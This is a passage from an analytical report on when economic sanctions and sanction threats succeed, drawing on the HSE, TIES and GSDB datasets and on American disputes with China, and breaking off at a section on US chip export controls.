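Walentek and colleagues studied TIES cases with a recorded threat and tested three explanations for success: the sanctions would cost the target a lot, the target knew the sender well enough to believe the threat, or the sender would face criticism at home for backing down. To show how hard these are to separate, they cite an American threat in 1991 to cancel a $10 billion loan to Israel unless it stopped building settlements. By their account, Israel eventually gave way, and any of the three explanations could apply.

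The expected cost to the target had by far the strongest effect. TIES coders rated it minor, major or severe, based on news reports from the time. In the 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. A threat with a 25 percent chance of success at one level would have about a 66 percent chance at the next. But coders rated the expected cost minor in at least three-quarters of the cases for which they had information, so the estimate depends on relatively few costly threats.

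Higher costs also made imposed sanctions more successful, and Walentek and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the size of this effect from that of the effect on threats. Cost therefore helps explain which threats work, but not why threats would do better than sanctions.

The study measured how well two governments knew each other by counting the links between them in the worldwide network of formal alliances. A direct ally is one step away, and an ally's ally is two. Distance made no clear difference to how often threats succeeded. But between direct allies, threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions, and this advantage disappeared as the distance grew. Similarly, threats from democracies did not clearly succeed more often than threats from other governments, but they did succeed more often than sanctions that democracies imposed.

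Senders that had shown stronger commitment in earlier disputes were also more likely to succeed. Each step up a three-point scale of commitment roughly doubled the odds of success at the threat stage. This fits the idea that carrying out some threats makes later ones more credible, but the pattern could also arise because powerful governments are better at both showing commitment and winning.

### Deterring nuclear weapons programmes

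The test closest to arms control is Miller (2014), *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, which covers countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws threatening sanctions against countries that tried to build nuclear weapons, and the United States began to impose such sanctions regularly. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop programmes already under way, but have deterred other countries from starting their own.

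In his explanation, the selection effect occurs earlier, before the sender has threatened any particular country. A government that depends on the United States for trade or military protection has a lot to lose, so it decides not to start a programme. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions are least likely to move them. The observed success rate is low because it leaves out the governments that the prospect of sanctions had already deterred.

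Neither HSE nor TIES would show most of these successes, because researchers have no case to code when a government quietly decides not to build a nuclear weapon.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. The timing fits his argument, but exporting countries also restricted sales of nuclear materials from the mid-1970s, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), four specialists reviewed Miller's later book on the subject. They generally accepted that American sanctions had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but two thought he had paid too little attention to the supply of nuclear technology. One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, noted how hard it is to separate the effect of the export restrictions from that of American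 policy.

Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argued that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, the two superpowers worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because each expected that if it did not cooperate, the other would arm its own friends. If so, part of the decline came from this cooperation, and American threats alone would have achieved less.

Threats have sometimes stopped nuclear programmes that had already begun. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that this can happen when a government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The government then learns from a new threat that the risk is higher than it thought when it started. Taiwan is a difficult example if Pape is right about its secret reprocessing.

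In Miller's results, demands that a government not start something appear to work fairly well if it depends on the sender, but demands that it stop something it has already chosen to do, despite a foreseeable risk of sanctions, have usually failed. A single success rate would combine these two kinds of demand. A demand that China limit its existing AI programmes would be of the second kind.

A target also has to believe that yielding will spare it from sanctions. The game assumes this by setting the target's payoff from yielding at 0. Miller (2019) argues that once the United States has struck a bargain, it should make relief prompt and meaningful, and should sometimes also lift sanctions imposed over other disputes. If the United States keeps sanctions in place until the target also changes its behaviour on many other issues, the target has less reason to give way on nuclear weapons.

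## Why modest demands succeed more often than major ones

Senders win more often when they ask for little. In the 2007 HSE dataset, modest demands succeed about half the time, while each class of ambitious demand succeeds less than a third of the time. The table gives the counts from Hufbauer and colleagues and one example dispute for each kind of demand.

| Sender's goal | Example | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
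|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | Greece wants Albania to shorten prison terms | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change and democratisation | The United States wants Manuel Noriega out of power in Panama | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | The League of Nations wants Italy to stop its conquest of Abyssinia | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Impairing military potential | CoCom restricts technology for the Soviet bloc | 9 | 29 | 31% |
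| Other major change | The Arab League wants Israel to accept a Palestinian homeland | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Sanctions with one of the four ambitious goals succeeded in 48 of 161 observations, or 30 percent. If the observations were independent, a gap as wide as the one between that rate and the 51 percent for modest goals would arise by chance only about once in a hundred samples. The differences among the ambitious goals are too small to interpret, since one more success against a military adventure would have raised that goal's rate from 21 to 26 percent.

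The gap in success rates between modest and ambitious demands has narrowed over time. In Hufbauer's 2014 table, modest demands succeeded in 7 of 11 episodes that began before 1970 (64 percent) and in 16 of 35 since then (46 percent). Ambitious demands succeeded close to 30 percent of the time in both periods. His essay gives a 22 percent success rate for recent ambitious goals other than regime change, but his counts show 15 successes in 53 episodes, which is 28 percent.

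Hufbauer and colleagues call a demand modest if it threatens neither the target country's current government nor its military capabilities. Settling a claim over seized property or freeing a few political prisoners usually qualifies. They may class a demand that seems small to the sender as major if the target takes the issue more seriously.

When sanctions come with several demands, researchers generally classify the dispute by the hardest one. They therefore count a campaign to free prisoners and remove a government as regime change, and judge it mainly by whether the government changed. If the government frees the prisoners but stays in power, that concession is not counted among the successes for modest demands.

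### The cost of holding out and the cost of giving in

A target can either bear the sanctions or give up what the sender demands. It should concede if the cost of the sanctions to it (C), multiplied by the chance that the sender will really impose and maintain them (p), is greater than the value it places on keeping its policy (V), or p × C > V.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sanction would cost a government $300 million and that the government is certain the sender will maintain it.

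| Demand | Value to the target of refusing | Cost of the sanction | Net gain from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a foreign prisoner | $50 million | $300 million | $250 million |
| End a missile programme | $2,000 million | $300 million | −$1,700 million |

The same sanction is enough to win the prisoner's release but not to end the missile programme. Doubling it to $600 million would change neither result. To end the programme, the sender would need a sanction almost seven times as costly as the original, or would have to offer the target something worth more than $1.7 billion in return.

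A small demand can also succeed even if the target can evade part of the sanction or doubts the threat. The government should release the prisoner as long as it sees more than a one in six chance that the sanction will last. In a dispute over AI, agreeing to hold talks would probably be a much smaller concession than agreeing to limit AI programmes, so a forecast has to specify which of the two it is predicting.

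Modest demands still fail if the sanctions cost the target almost nothing. In 1983 President Reagan imposed symbolic sanctions on the Soviet Union after its fighters shot down a Korean airliner. Hufbauer says that informed officials had little hope of changing Soviet policy. The HSE team classifies the demand as modest and the outcome as a failure.

At the other extreme, some demands may be so great that no sanction could win them. A dictator who agrees to hold free elections may lose his wealth and perhaps his life. Hufbauer and colleagues argue that in such cases sanctions can contribute only by helping more acceptable leaders win power. That replaces the target's leaders rather than persuading them to concede.

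The sender can also make conceding more attractive. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write in *How and when do sanctions work?* that a promise to suspend sanctions led to a diplomatic breakthrough with Libya in the 1990s. Libya surrendered the suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, and in 2003 it gave up its weapons programmes. The UN demand over the suspects counts as a modest success in the HSE dataset, though the campaign lasted 11 years.

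The value of a policy to the target can also change during a dispute. In the early 1990s the United States and the Netherlands asked Indonesia for limited improvements in human rights in East Timor, which it occupied. The HSE team classes this demand as modest, and it failed. After the Asian financial crisis helped bring down President Suharto, the two countries pressed Indonesia to give up the territory altogether, and the team counts that much larger demand as a success. Suharto's successors may have valued the territory less than he did, or needed foreign money more.

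### How much of the gap comes from the contribution score

A case counts as a success in HSE only if the outcome was good for the sender and sanctions contributed substantially to it. On the outcome score alone, senders got what they wanted about as often in major disputes as in modest ones.

| | Modest demands (43) | Ambitious demands (161) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender achieved at least part of its aim | 24 (56%) | 87 (54%) |
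| Sender achieved it and sanctions contributed substantially | 22 (51%) | 48 (30%) |
| Share of good outcomes credited to sanctions | 92% | 55% |

Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the contribution score. Hufbauer and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression on 184 observations, which controlled for the cost of the sanctions, earlier relations between the two countries, the target's type of government and other factors. A modest goal raised the odds of an HSE success about fourfold but had no clear effect on the outcome score alone.

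This pattern fits the comparison of costs if senders won their ambitious demands by other means, such as war or a coup. The HSE team records whether a sender also used covert action, a show of force or regular military action. Senders did so in only 7 of the 43 disputes over modest demands, and failed in 5 of those 7. They succeeded in 20 of the other 36, or 56 percent.

Force was much more common in disputes over military potential. It accompanied 7 of the 9 successes and 7 of the 20 failures. In the 15 disputes without force, sanctions succeeded only twice, or 13 percent of the time. Those two successes are probably the American threats that led South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear reprocessing, and Pape disputes the Taiwan case. For a sender that does not intend to use force, the gap in success rates between modest demands and demands about military capability may therefore be much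 wider than the published gap of 51 to 31 percent.

However, the scorers may also have given sanctions too much credit in the modest disputes. When a small country changes a policy after a sanction, with no war or other dramatic event to share the credit, sanctions are the obvious explanation, even if the government had its own reasons for the change. Modest demands still did better by Pape's much stricter standard, with 4 successes in 51 entries (8 percent) compared with 1 in 69 for ambitious goals.

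### Whether the coders sorted the demands fairly

The HSE team decided which demands were modest after the disputes had ended, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced its decisions. A demand that a target quickly granted can look modest in hindsight.

Some of the labels are surprising. Western pressure on Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956 counts as a modest success, although Britain and France invaded Egypt over the canal. India's objection to Nepal's ties with China counts as a major demand. Relabeling a few cases would not matter much, because the two success rates would be equal only if 11 of the 22 modest successes moved to the ambitious classes.

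The team's reclassification of disputes between editions is a bigger concern, because modest demands had no advantage in the 1990 edition. Moving 13 failures from the ambitious classes back to the modest class would restore the earlier number of modest failures and shrink the advantage of modest demands in the 2007 edition from 21 percentage points to 7.

Hufbauer and colleagues had a good reason to reclassify some of these disputes. They point out that a president may see little difference between a foreign campaign for clean elections and one to drive him from office. Their rule sorts demands by what the target stands to lose by conceding, which is also what the target weighs against the harm from sanctions. But they applied the rule knowing which campaigns had failed. A better test would have coders sort the demands using only documents from before each outcome.

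Senders also choose what to ask for. If they make small demands mainly when they expect to win, the success rate for modest demands overstates how often they would succeed by asking for less in other disputes. The regression makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap, but it cannot control for what senders privately expected.

The trade figures also suggest that senders do not reserve small demands for their most dependent targets. On average, targets of modest demands did about 21 percent of their trade with the sender, compared with 39 percent for targets of regime change. The HSE dataset includes few threats, so it probably understates how often small demands succeed by missing those that targets granted before any sanctions took effect.

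TIES, whose coders did not use the HSE classes, provides some support. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats failed more often in disputes over military action, territory and weapons supplies, which matter greatly to most targets. The evidence that large demands are harder to win is fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain, so a forecaster should not treat the 51 percent rate for modest demands as precise.

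### Success by objective in the GSDB

The GSDB sorts cases into nine categories by the objective the sender announced. These categories do not separate small demands from large ones, as measured by how much the target would lose by complying.

In the largest category, the defence of human rights, the shares from Felbermayr and colleagues imply that about 67 percent of finished cases succeeded, 8 percent ended in a settlement and 25 percent failed. These figures are not directly comparable with the HSE rate of 51 percent for modest demands, because that rate also depends on the contribution score.

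Some other results fit the idea that governments weigh the harm from sanctions against what they would lose by conceding. In the 95 cases where sanctions were meant to destabilise a regime, they often failed. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one. Once a war has begun, a government has already suffered some of the losses and may fear that stopping will look like defeat.

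Sanctions aimed at changing a specific policy fail more often than those with other non-security objectives, such as promoting democracy, which seems to contradict this pattern. But these failure rates are shares of all cases, including unfinished ones, so they make older objectives look worse. If half of all finished sanctions failed, whatever their objective, an objective with no unfinished cases would have a 50 percent failure rate, while one with 40 percent of its cases still in force would have a 30 percent rate.

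The age of the cases probably explains some of the difference. Policy change was the objective in over 60 percent of cases in the 1950s but in less than 10 percent by the 2020s, so most of these disputes have had time to end. Human rights sanctions are much more recent. The same problem affects the figures for destabilising regimes, which was also a common objective in the 1950s and is now rare.

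A hazard model avoids much of this problem by estimating the chance that a sanction still in force will end in a particular way in a given year. Felbermayr and colleagues report results from such a model, which Caetano and colleagues (2023) fitted to GSDB data. Targets were more likely to comply or settle when the sender wanted to promote democracy, and less likely when it wanted a policy change, a change of regime or an end to support for terrorism. Senders were more likely to give up when their objective was human rights.

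The result for regime change agrees with the HSE dataset, but the others are harder to reconcile with it. The HSE team puts most campaigns for democracy in the same class as regime change, where the success rate is 31 percent, and it treats some human rights demands as modest. The categories may be too broad to resolve the difference. "Human rights" can mean freeing one dissident or dismantling a secret police force, and "democracy" can mean allowing an election that the government expects to win.

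### Coercing, constraining and signalling

The UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, judges sanctions separately by what they were meant to do. Targeted sanctions restrict particular people, groups or goods instead of a whole economy. The consortium's database covers all those the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, it divides 23 country programmes into 63 episodes and evaluates each for three possible aims:

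- Coercing means getting the target to change its behaviour, which is the only aim that requires a concession.
- Constraining means making it harder for the target to obtain the money, weapons or other resources it needs for a forbidden activity.
- Signalling means showing the target, or others who might imitate it, that it has violated an international norm.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that UN sanctions were effective in coercing 10 percent of the time and in constraining or signalling 27 percent of the time. Even if the UN was trying to coerce the target in all 63 episodes, 10 percent would be only about six successes.

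One measure can serve more than one aim, and it may achieve one but not another. Freezing the assets of someone who finances terrorism may persuade him to stop, and leaves the group with less money if he does not. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, but Hufbauer and colleagues believe that restrictions on key components delayed both programmes by years. By the consortium's definitions, those sanctions would have failed to coerce but at least partly succeeded in constraining.

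The low rate for coercion is consistent with the idea that large demands usually fail. Many UN targets were fighting civil wars or were committed to a cause, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that such groups will endure severe hardship before giving way. But the consortium's overall rates do not compare large demands with small ones, so they are not a test of that idea. The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for estimating the chance of a concession, because a sanction can constrain a target or send a signal without winning a concession.

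Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that targets are more likely to comply with narrow demands, such as handing over suspects or holding an election, than with several vague ones, such as improving human rights. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, similarly advise governments to choose a limited goal and state it publicly from the start. When the demand is clear, the target knows what it must do to have the sanctions lifted, and the sender finds it harder to add demands later.

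A narrow demand can still be a major one. Holding an election is a specific act, but the HSE team classifies campaigns for free elections as regime change because the government may lose power. A clear demand can help a target decide whether to comply, but it does not reduce what the target would have to give up.

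## How cost, rivalry, allies and third countries change the odds

Besides the size of the demand, a target weighs how much the sanctions hurt, whether the two governments expect to clash again, whether other countries join in, and whether someone else can supply what the sender withholds. Researchers have tested all four as predictors of success, and their results often conflict. For example, of six earlier studies on whether sanctions work better against friendly countries, three found that they do, two found the opposite and one found no difference.

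*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists those six studies and suggests that much of the disagreement comes from researchers' choice of control variables. A factor can look important in one regression and unimportant when the researcher adds or drops another variable, and most articles report only a few of the possible combinations.

### Which factors hold up across 262,143 models

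To get around this, Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors from the literature and ran a regression for every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. They call a factor robust if its effect has the same direction and is statistically significant whichever other factors are in the model. A weakly robust factor keeps its direction but is significant in only about half of the models.

They used the first version of TIES, which covers 1971 to 2000, and counted negotiated settlements as successes. The table shows the results most relevant to a large rival.

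| Factor | All cases (842) | Imposed sanctions (510) | Threats (664) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or severe cost to the target | Robust, helps | Robust, helps | Robust, helps |
| Sender acts through an international institution | Robust, helps | Robust, helps | Robust, helps |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | Weak, helps | Weak, helps | Unclear |
| Sender offers inducements | Weak, helps | Unclear | Weak, helps |
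| Sanction restricts exports to the target | Weak, hurts | Unclear | Weak, hurts |
| Target is a democracy | Weak, hurts | Unclear | Weak, hurts |
| Alliance, rivalry, relative power, several senders | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the first two factors are robust at every stage. The cost result matches what Walentek and colleagues later found for threats. Both findings have the same weakness, which is that few threats in TIES carried more than a minor expected cost.

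Inducements can be useful and still look ineffective when only imposed sanctions are counted. Bapat and colleagues suggest that targets open to an offer accept it at the threat stage, so the targets that refuse it and face sanctions are the harder cases.

Their finding on the importance of the issue is hard to use. They report that threats succeed more often in disputes over important issues such as territory, weapons proliferation or human rights, but their analysis of all cases shows a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Morgan and Kobayashi, who used the later version of TIES and a narrower list of important issues, found that threats over such issues failed more often.

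The lack of a clear effect for rivalry or relative power also needs careful interpretation. Bapat and colleagues tested whether each factor matters on average and did not examine combinations, such as a costly sanction against a rival. Their measure of power is an index that includes population, troop numbers and steel production as well as military spending. China already came close to the United States on that index in the 1990s, when its economy was less than a tenth as large. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether sanctions work against a target whose economy is close in size to the sender's.

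Some factors may also matter only for certain goals. Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff (1997), in *On the Determinants of the Success of Economic Sanctions*, analysed the HSE cases from 1914 to 1989. When the sender wanted to destabilise a government, the main predictor of success was how stable that government was at the start. For other goals, the main predictor was whether the sender used financial sanctions. A regression that mixes the two kinds of goal would obscure both results.

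### Why a rival may refuse even a cheap concession

In Drezner's theory of conflict expectations, a target government that expects many more disputes with the sender has two reasons to hold out. A concession may strengthen the sender for the next dispute, and it may give the target a reputation for yielding, which invites further demands. Drezner set out the theory as a game-theoretic model in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and at greater length in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999).

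The earlier comparison should also include these later losses. If F is what the target will lose in future disputes by conceding now, it should concede only if p × C > V + F.

In an invented example, a sanction is certain and would cost the target 300, but the target values the policy at only 50. Yielding now would cost the target 40 more in each future dispute.

| Target | Future disputes expected | V | F | Total cost of conceding | Cost of the sanction | Decision |
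|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 2 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 300 | Concedes |
| Rival | 10 | 50 | 400 | 450 | 300 | Holds out |

The demand and the sanction are the same in both disputes, but the rival refuses because it expects eight extra disputes. A sender that looked only at V would wrongly think it had more than enough leverage.

F also depends on what the sender demands. Giving up a weapon weakens a rival in every later dispute. Releasing a prisoner does not, though it may damage the rival's reputation for standing firm. A demand that binds both sides equally should harm the target less in future disputes than one that binds only the target.

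The sender, by contrast, becomes more willing to impose sanctions when it expects more conflict. If a sanction would cost the sender 100 and an ally 300, the sender will avoid it unless it expects a concession. Against a rival, the sender may value the damage itself. Drezner therefore expects governments to sanction their adversaries often and get little, and to sanction their allies rarely and get more. Collections of imposed sanctions therefore contain many disputes between adversaries, which is another reason their success rates are low.

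The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* uses the same reasoning to explain why American sanctions have generally failed to achieve their stated goals against Iran, Iraq, Cuba, North Korea and China. In 1991, by contrast, Washington held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, which eventually gave way.

The HSE data fit the theory well. Hufbauer's 2014 essay for Cato Unbound gives success rates of 46 percent when relations between sender and target had been cordial, 33 percent when neutral and 18 percent when antagonistic.

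The success rate for hostile pairs may still overstate how well sanctions work. Hufbauer says that force or the threat of it accompanied most partly successful cases between adversaries. If the same is true of the successes counted in this rate, fewer than 9 percent of all disputes between adversaries ended in success without either.

Governments seldom try to overthrow their friends and often trade more with them, so hostile targets tend to face larger demands from senders with less leverage. This probably explains some of the difference between friends and adversaries, but the three HSE percentages do not separate these influences from the expectation of future conflict.

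The pattern does not appear in TIES. In Bapat and colleagues' models, neither an alliance nor an enduring rivalry had a systematic effect on success at any stage. Almost half of the TIES cases are trade disputes, many of them between friendly countries, and their outcomes may depend little on whether the governments expect political conflict. Drezner's argument is plausible, and the HSE figures support it for political disputes, but they do not justify lowering the estimated odds of success by a precise amount when the countries are rivals.

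### What a coalition adds

In the TIES data, sanctions succeed more often when several countries act together. Among cases with a known outcome, Morgan and colleagues find that targets gave way, fully or in part, in 170 of 335 multilateral cases (51 percent) and 214 of 689 unilateral ones (31 percent). Settlements do not count as successes. The gap of 20 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 13 to 26, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

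The 71 American threats over the International Criminal Court do not explain the gap either. Suppose all of them were unilateral cases with a known outcome. Without them, the unilateral success rate would be between 23 percent (if every threat had worked) and 35 percent (if every one had failed), still well below 51 percent.

Whether adding partners causes success is much less clear. Governments join a coalition more readily when the target has plainly broken a rule, when they think it will give way, or when the sanctions will cost them little. A single sender would have succeeded in some of those disputes. Coalitions also became more common after the Cold War, as the number of successful sanctions rose. The end of superpower rivalry may explain both trends. During the Cold War, a target that lost one superpower's trade could often turn to the other.

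The regressions support this caution. When Bapat and colleagues controlled for other factors, having several senders made no systematic difference, but acting through an international institution did. Drury had similarly found in the HSE data that cooperation among senders lowered the chance of success only when no international organisation was involved.

An institution may help because each member of a coalition gains by letting the others bear the cost. If one country bans exports and its partner quietly fills the orders, the first country loses sales but does little harm to the target. An institution with agreed rules can make such cheating easier to notice and harder to excuse. It can also stop members from adding their own demands, which would make a settlement harder to reach.

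Selection could also produce this result, because the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions only if no permanent member objects. UN sanctions therefore fall only on targets that no permanent member is willing to protect. China is a permanent member and can veto any UN sanctions against it, so a sender could organise a coalition against China only through a narrower body or an informal agreement. Neither dataset gives a success rate for informal coalitions against a major power.

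### When competitors take over the trade

To sanction a target, a government has to make its own companies comply. Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon built a bargaining model around this problem in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2015). When a government forbids its companies to sell to the target, foreign competitors can take those sales and may keep them after the dispute ends. The companies therefore have reason to evade the rules or lobby against them, and the government has reason to enforce them loosely.

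Suppose, again with invented figures, that a policy is worth 300 to the target. It would lose 500 under fully enforced sanctions, so it would concede if it expected full enforcement. But full enforcement would also lose the sender's companies 200 in business, and winning the dispute is worth only 150 to the sender. The target can see that full enforcement isn't worthwhile for the sender. If it expects half of the trade to continue, it expects to lose 250, which is less than the 300 it would give up by conceding, so it holds out.

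When the sender's companies hold a large share of the target's market, both they and the target therefore have more to lose from a cutoff. This could be one reason studies disagree about whether trade ties help the sender. It also suggests that a sender gains most from cutting off a product that only its own companies can make, because no competitor can replace them and they can expect to recover their customers.

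Governments can also replace the lost trade deliberately. Researchers call a third country that does this a black knight. The best-known example is the Soviet Union, which bought Cuban sugar and supplied Cuba with oil after the United States cut off trade. Such help should considerably reduce the chance that sanctions succeed, because it lowers their cost to the target, and cost is one of the two factors that Bapat and colleagues found to be robustly linked to success.

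The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the logic. Drury finds that third countries undermine sanctions only when the target originally depended on the sender for imports. That is reasonable, since a target that bought little from the sender has little to replace. But the dependence that gives the sender leverage is also the condition under which outside help matters most.

Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, call the evidence that outside assistance weakens sanctions surprisingly limited. They suggest that aid can even help the sender if the donor makes it conditional on compliance, or if it keeps the target from looking for other trading partners. These effects are possible, but they involve a donor that wants the sanctions to succeed, whereas a black knight wants them to fail. A study that groups the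 two kinds of donor together could easily find no effect.

Third countries may also matter more over time, because a competitor needs months or years to expand production and the target needs time to change suppliers. Morgan and Kobayashi argue that a target that has already adjusted may gain little by yielding. A sanction can therefore be most likely to win concessions before anyone has adapted to it, even if the sender keeps tightening the rules.

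### How far the statistical findings can be trusted

In an early reanalysis of the HSE data, Drury found that most of the relationships behind the HSE team's policy recommendations were not statistically significant. Some of the advice, such as that on cooperation among senders, held only under certain conditions.

In 2021, Demena and co-authors published a meta-analysis, a statistical study of earlier studies, on publication bias in sanctions research. Demena and van Bergeijk extended its data for their 2025 paper, collecting 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. The estimates concern how much sender and target traded before the sanctions, how good their relations were, and how long the sanctions lasted.

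Publication bias arises when researchers and journals favour striking results. Small, imprecise studies then report larger effects than precise ones, because only their large effects pass a significance test. Demena and van Bergeijk look for this pattern with the equation

t = b₁ + b₀ × (1/SE)

where t is an estimate divided by its standard error and SE is the standard error. If there were no bias, b₁ would be close to zero. The other coefficient, b₀, measures the effect that remains after the correction. In the full version they also allow for differences in data, methods and authors.

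They find modest bias for trade and duration (0.35 and 0.34 in absolute value) and substantial bias for prior relations (1.37). After correcting for it, they conclude that sanctions succeed more often when the two countries traded heavily, had good relations and settled the dispute quickly.

The table gives their estimates for a study that follows what they consider best practice, which includes using HSE data. The last column is a rough calculation that replaces the HSE adjustment with the TIES one.

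| Factor | Estimates collected | Share using HSE data | Share using TIES | Best-practice effect, HSE data | Same effect, TIES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade before the sanctions | 174 | 53% | 25% | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Good prior relations | 83 | 69% | 10% | 0.70 | −0.97 |
| Longer duration | 77 | 84% | 5% | −0.01 | −0.19 |

With HSE data, each step from antagonistic to neutral to cordial relations roughly doubles the odds of success (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.7). This closely matches the difference between the success rates in Hufbauer's essay, but most of the estimates come from the same dataset, so the match is not independent confirmation. With TIES data, the effect of good relations would be negative, so the apparent advantage against friends depends heavily on the dataset. The negative figure is based on only about eight estimates, too few to show that sanctions work better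 against enemies.

The size of the trade effect has no clear meaning, because some studies measure trade by volume and others as a share of the target's total trade. Its direction is also uncertain, since the average estimate was negative before any correction.

The effect of duration is close to zero in HSE data, and even a large effect would be hard to interpret. Successful sanctions in Hufbauer's table lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.5. This could mean that sanctions lose force with time, or simply that disputes end when the target gives way and otherwise continue.

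Demena and van Bergeijk's 2025 paper seems mistaken in concluding that high costs to the target and cooperation among senders reduce the chance of success. That conclusion would contradict Bapat and colleagues on cost. The paper's variables record whether a study controlled for cost or cooperation, so they can show that such controls change the estimated effect of trade or prior relations, but not that costly sanctions fail more often.

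The datasets also disagree on how the target's type of government affects success. In Hufbauer's table, sanctions succeeded in 47 percent of cases against democracies, 34 percent against mixed regimes and 27 percent against autocracies. In the TIES models, sanctions against democracies did slightly worse. China's political system could therefore be a reason to raise or lower a forecast, depending on the dataset.

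Cost to the target is the best-supported factor, although earlier studies disagreed about it too. Institutional involvement comes next, but the evidence for it has a selection problem. Rivalry has a good theory behind it and strong support in one dataset. The evidence on the other factors is too unstable to justify changing a base rate by any definite amount.

### China's record as a target

Even a complete tally of outcomes for the roughly 45 TIES cases against China would give only an imprecise base rate. If half were trade disputes, as in the full dataset, about 23 political cases would remain. If seven of those succeeded, the success rate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 16 to 51 percent.

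Morgan and colleagues do not break down outcomes by target in the paper that introduces the dataset. The last column of the table below therefore shows this report's own coding of the main American disputes with China after 1989, using their outcome codes.

| Dispute | American demand | What happened | Closest TIES outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen crackdown, from 1989 | Improve human rights | Washington lifted some sanctions but kept its ban on arms sales | Unfinished |
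| Intellectual property, 1991–92 | Protect patents and copyright | Agreement in January 1992, before any tariffs | Settlement or partial acquiescence to a threat |
| Trade status, 1993–94 | Make overall, significant progress on human rights | President Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway | Capitulation by the sender at the threat stage |
| Missile parts for Pakistan, 1993–94 | Stop missile exports | China made a pledge in October 1994 and Washington lifted the sanctions | Settlement or partial acquiescence after sanctions |
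| Intellectual property, 1994–95 | Enforce the law against piracy | Agreement in February 1995, as tariffs were about to start | Settlement or partial acquiescence to a threat |
| Intellectual property, 1996 | Close factories making pirated discs | Agreement in June 1996, before any tariffs | Settlement or partial acquiescence to a threat |

For the Cold War, the HSE dataset adds the ChinCom embargo, which it counts as a failure.

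The disputes over intellectual property and trade status had the same sender and target and took place within a few years of each other, but they ended very differently. In May 1993 Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal tariff rates conditional on progress in human rights. Losing those rates would have affected most of China's exports to the United States, which were worth about $30 billion a year, but the threat failed. In the 1995 dispute over piracy, Washington threatened tariffs on only about $1 billion of goods and got an agreement.

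The potential cost to China explains this only when compared with the cost to the United States. Carrying out the threat over trade status would have been very expensive for American importers and for companies that hoped to sell or invest in China. They lobbied against it, and Beijing had good reason to doubt that Clinton would follow through. In the formula, C was large but p was small. The tariffs over piracy covered a limited list of goods, so Washington could impose them without much harm to its own economy.

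The demands also differed. Unlike protecting copyright, releasing political prisoners and easing controls in Tibet touched on the Communist Party's hold on power and would have invited more pressure of the same kind if China had given way in public. China also had its own reasons to improve its laws, because it wanted foreign investment and membership of the World Trade Organization. When Clinton separated trade from human rights in May 1994, he acknowledged that China had not made the overall progress he had asked for.

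A dataset with a separate case for each threat could count the three agreements on intellectual property as three successes, which would overstate what China conceded. Washington threatened tariffs again in 1995 and 1996 largely because China had not enforced its earlier promises. By 1997, the three agreements might have looked like a single demand that China had met slowly and in part.

The missile dispute has more in common with arms control. In August 1993 the United States restricted exports of satellites and other technology to China, and it lifted the restrictions after Beijing promised not to export missiles above a certain range and payload. The expectation of future conflict therefore does not rule out such bargains. But the promise covered only exports and did not limit China's own arsenal. It also did not end the dispute, and in 2001 Washington imposed new sanctions over missile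 sales to Pakistan.

### How few targets are near the sender's size

All these disputes took place when China was much weaker economically than it is now. At market exchange rates, its economy was about 8 percent the size of the American one in 1994 and less than a fifth in 2005, the last year in TIES. By 2024 it was almost two-thirds the size. A larger economy has more suppliers at home, can spend more on replacing what it cannot buy, and can retaliate more forcefully. TIES contains no case of China responding to American pressure at its present size.

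Cases against other large targets are a poor substitute. The United States, Japan and the European Union are the targets in 16 percent of TIES cases, but many of the senders were much smaller. Japan and the EU together are the targets in about 9 percent, so a sender the size of the United States faced one of them in at most that share of cases, and many of those were probably trade disputes between allies.

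The Soviet Union is the only earlier target that was both a military rival of the United States and a large economy. It is not among the five most frequent targets in TIES, so it has fewer than about 44 cases over the whole period, including any disputes with senders other than the United States. The other long-standing adversaries in the sanctions record, such as Cuba, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, had economies a small fraction of the size of the American one. Regressions can estimate the effect of rivalry from these countries and the effect of size from Japan and Europe, but very few cases show what happens when a target is both large and hostile.

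## Whether the chip controls on China fit the datasets

It is unclear whether the chip controls, which target a large and hostile country, belong in the sanctions datasets. Most of the datasets cover disputes in which the sender wanted the target to do something. American officials gave several reasons for the controls between 2022 and 2024, but getting China to negotiate on AI was not one of them.

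### What officials said the controls were for

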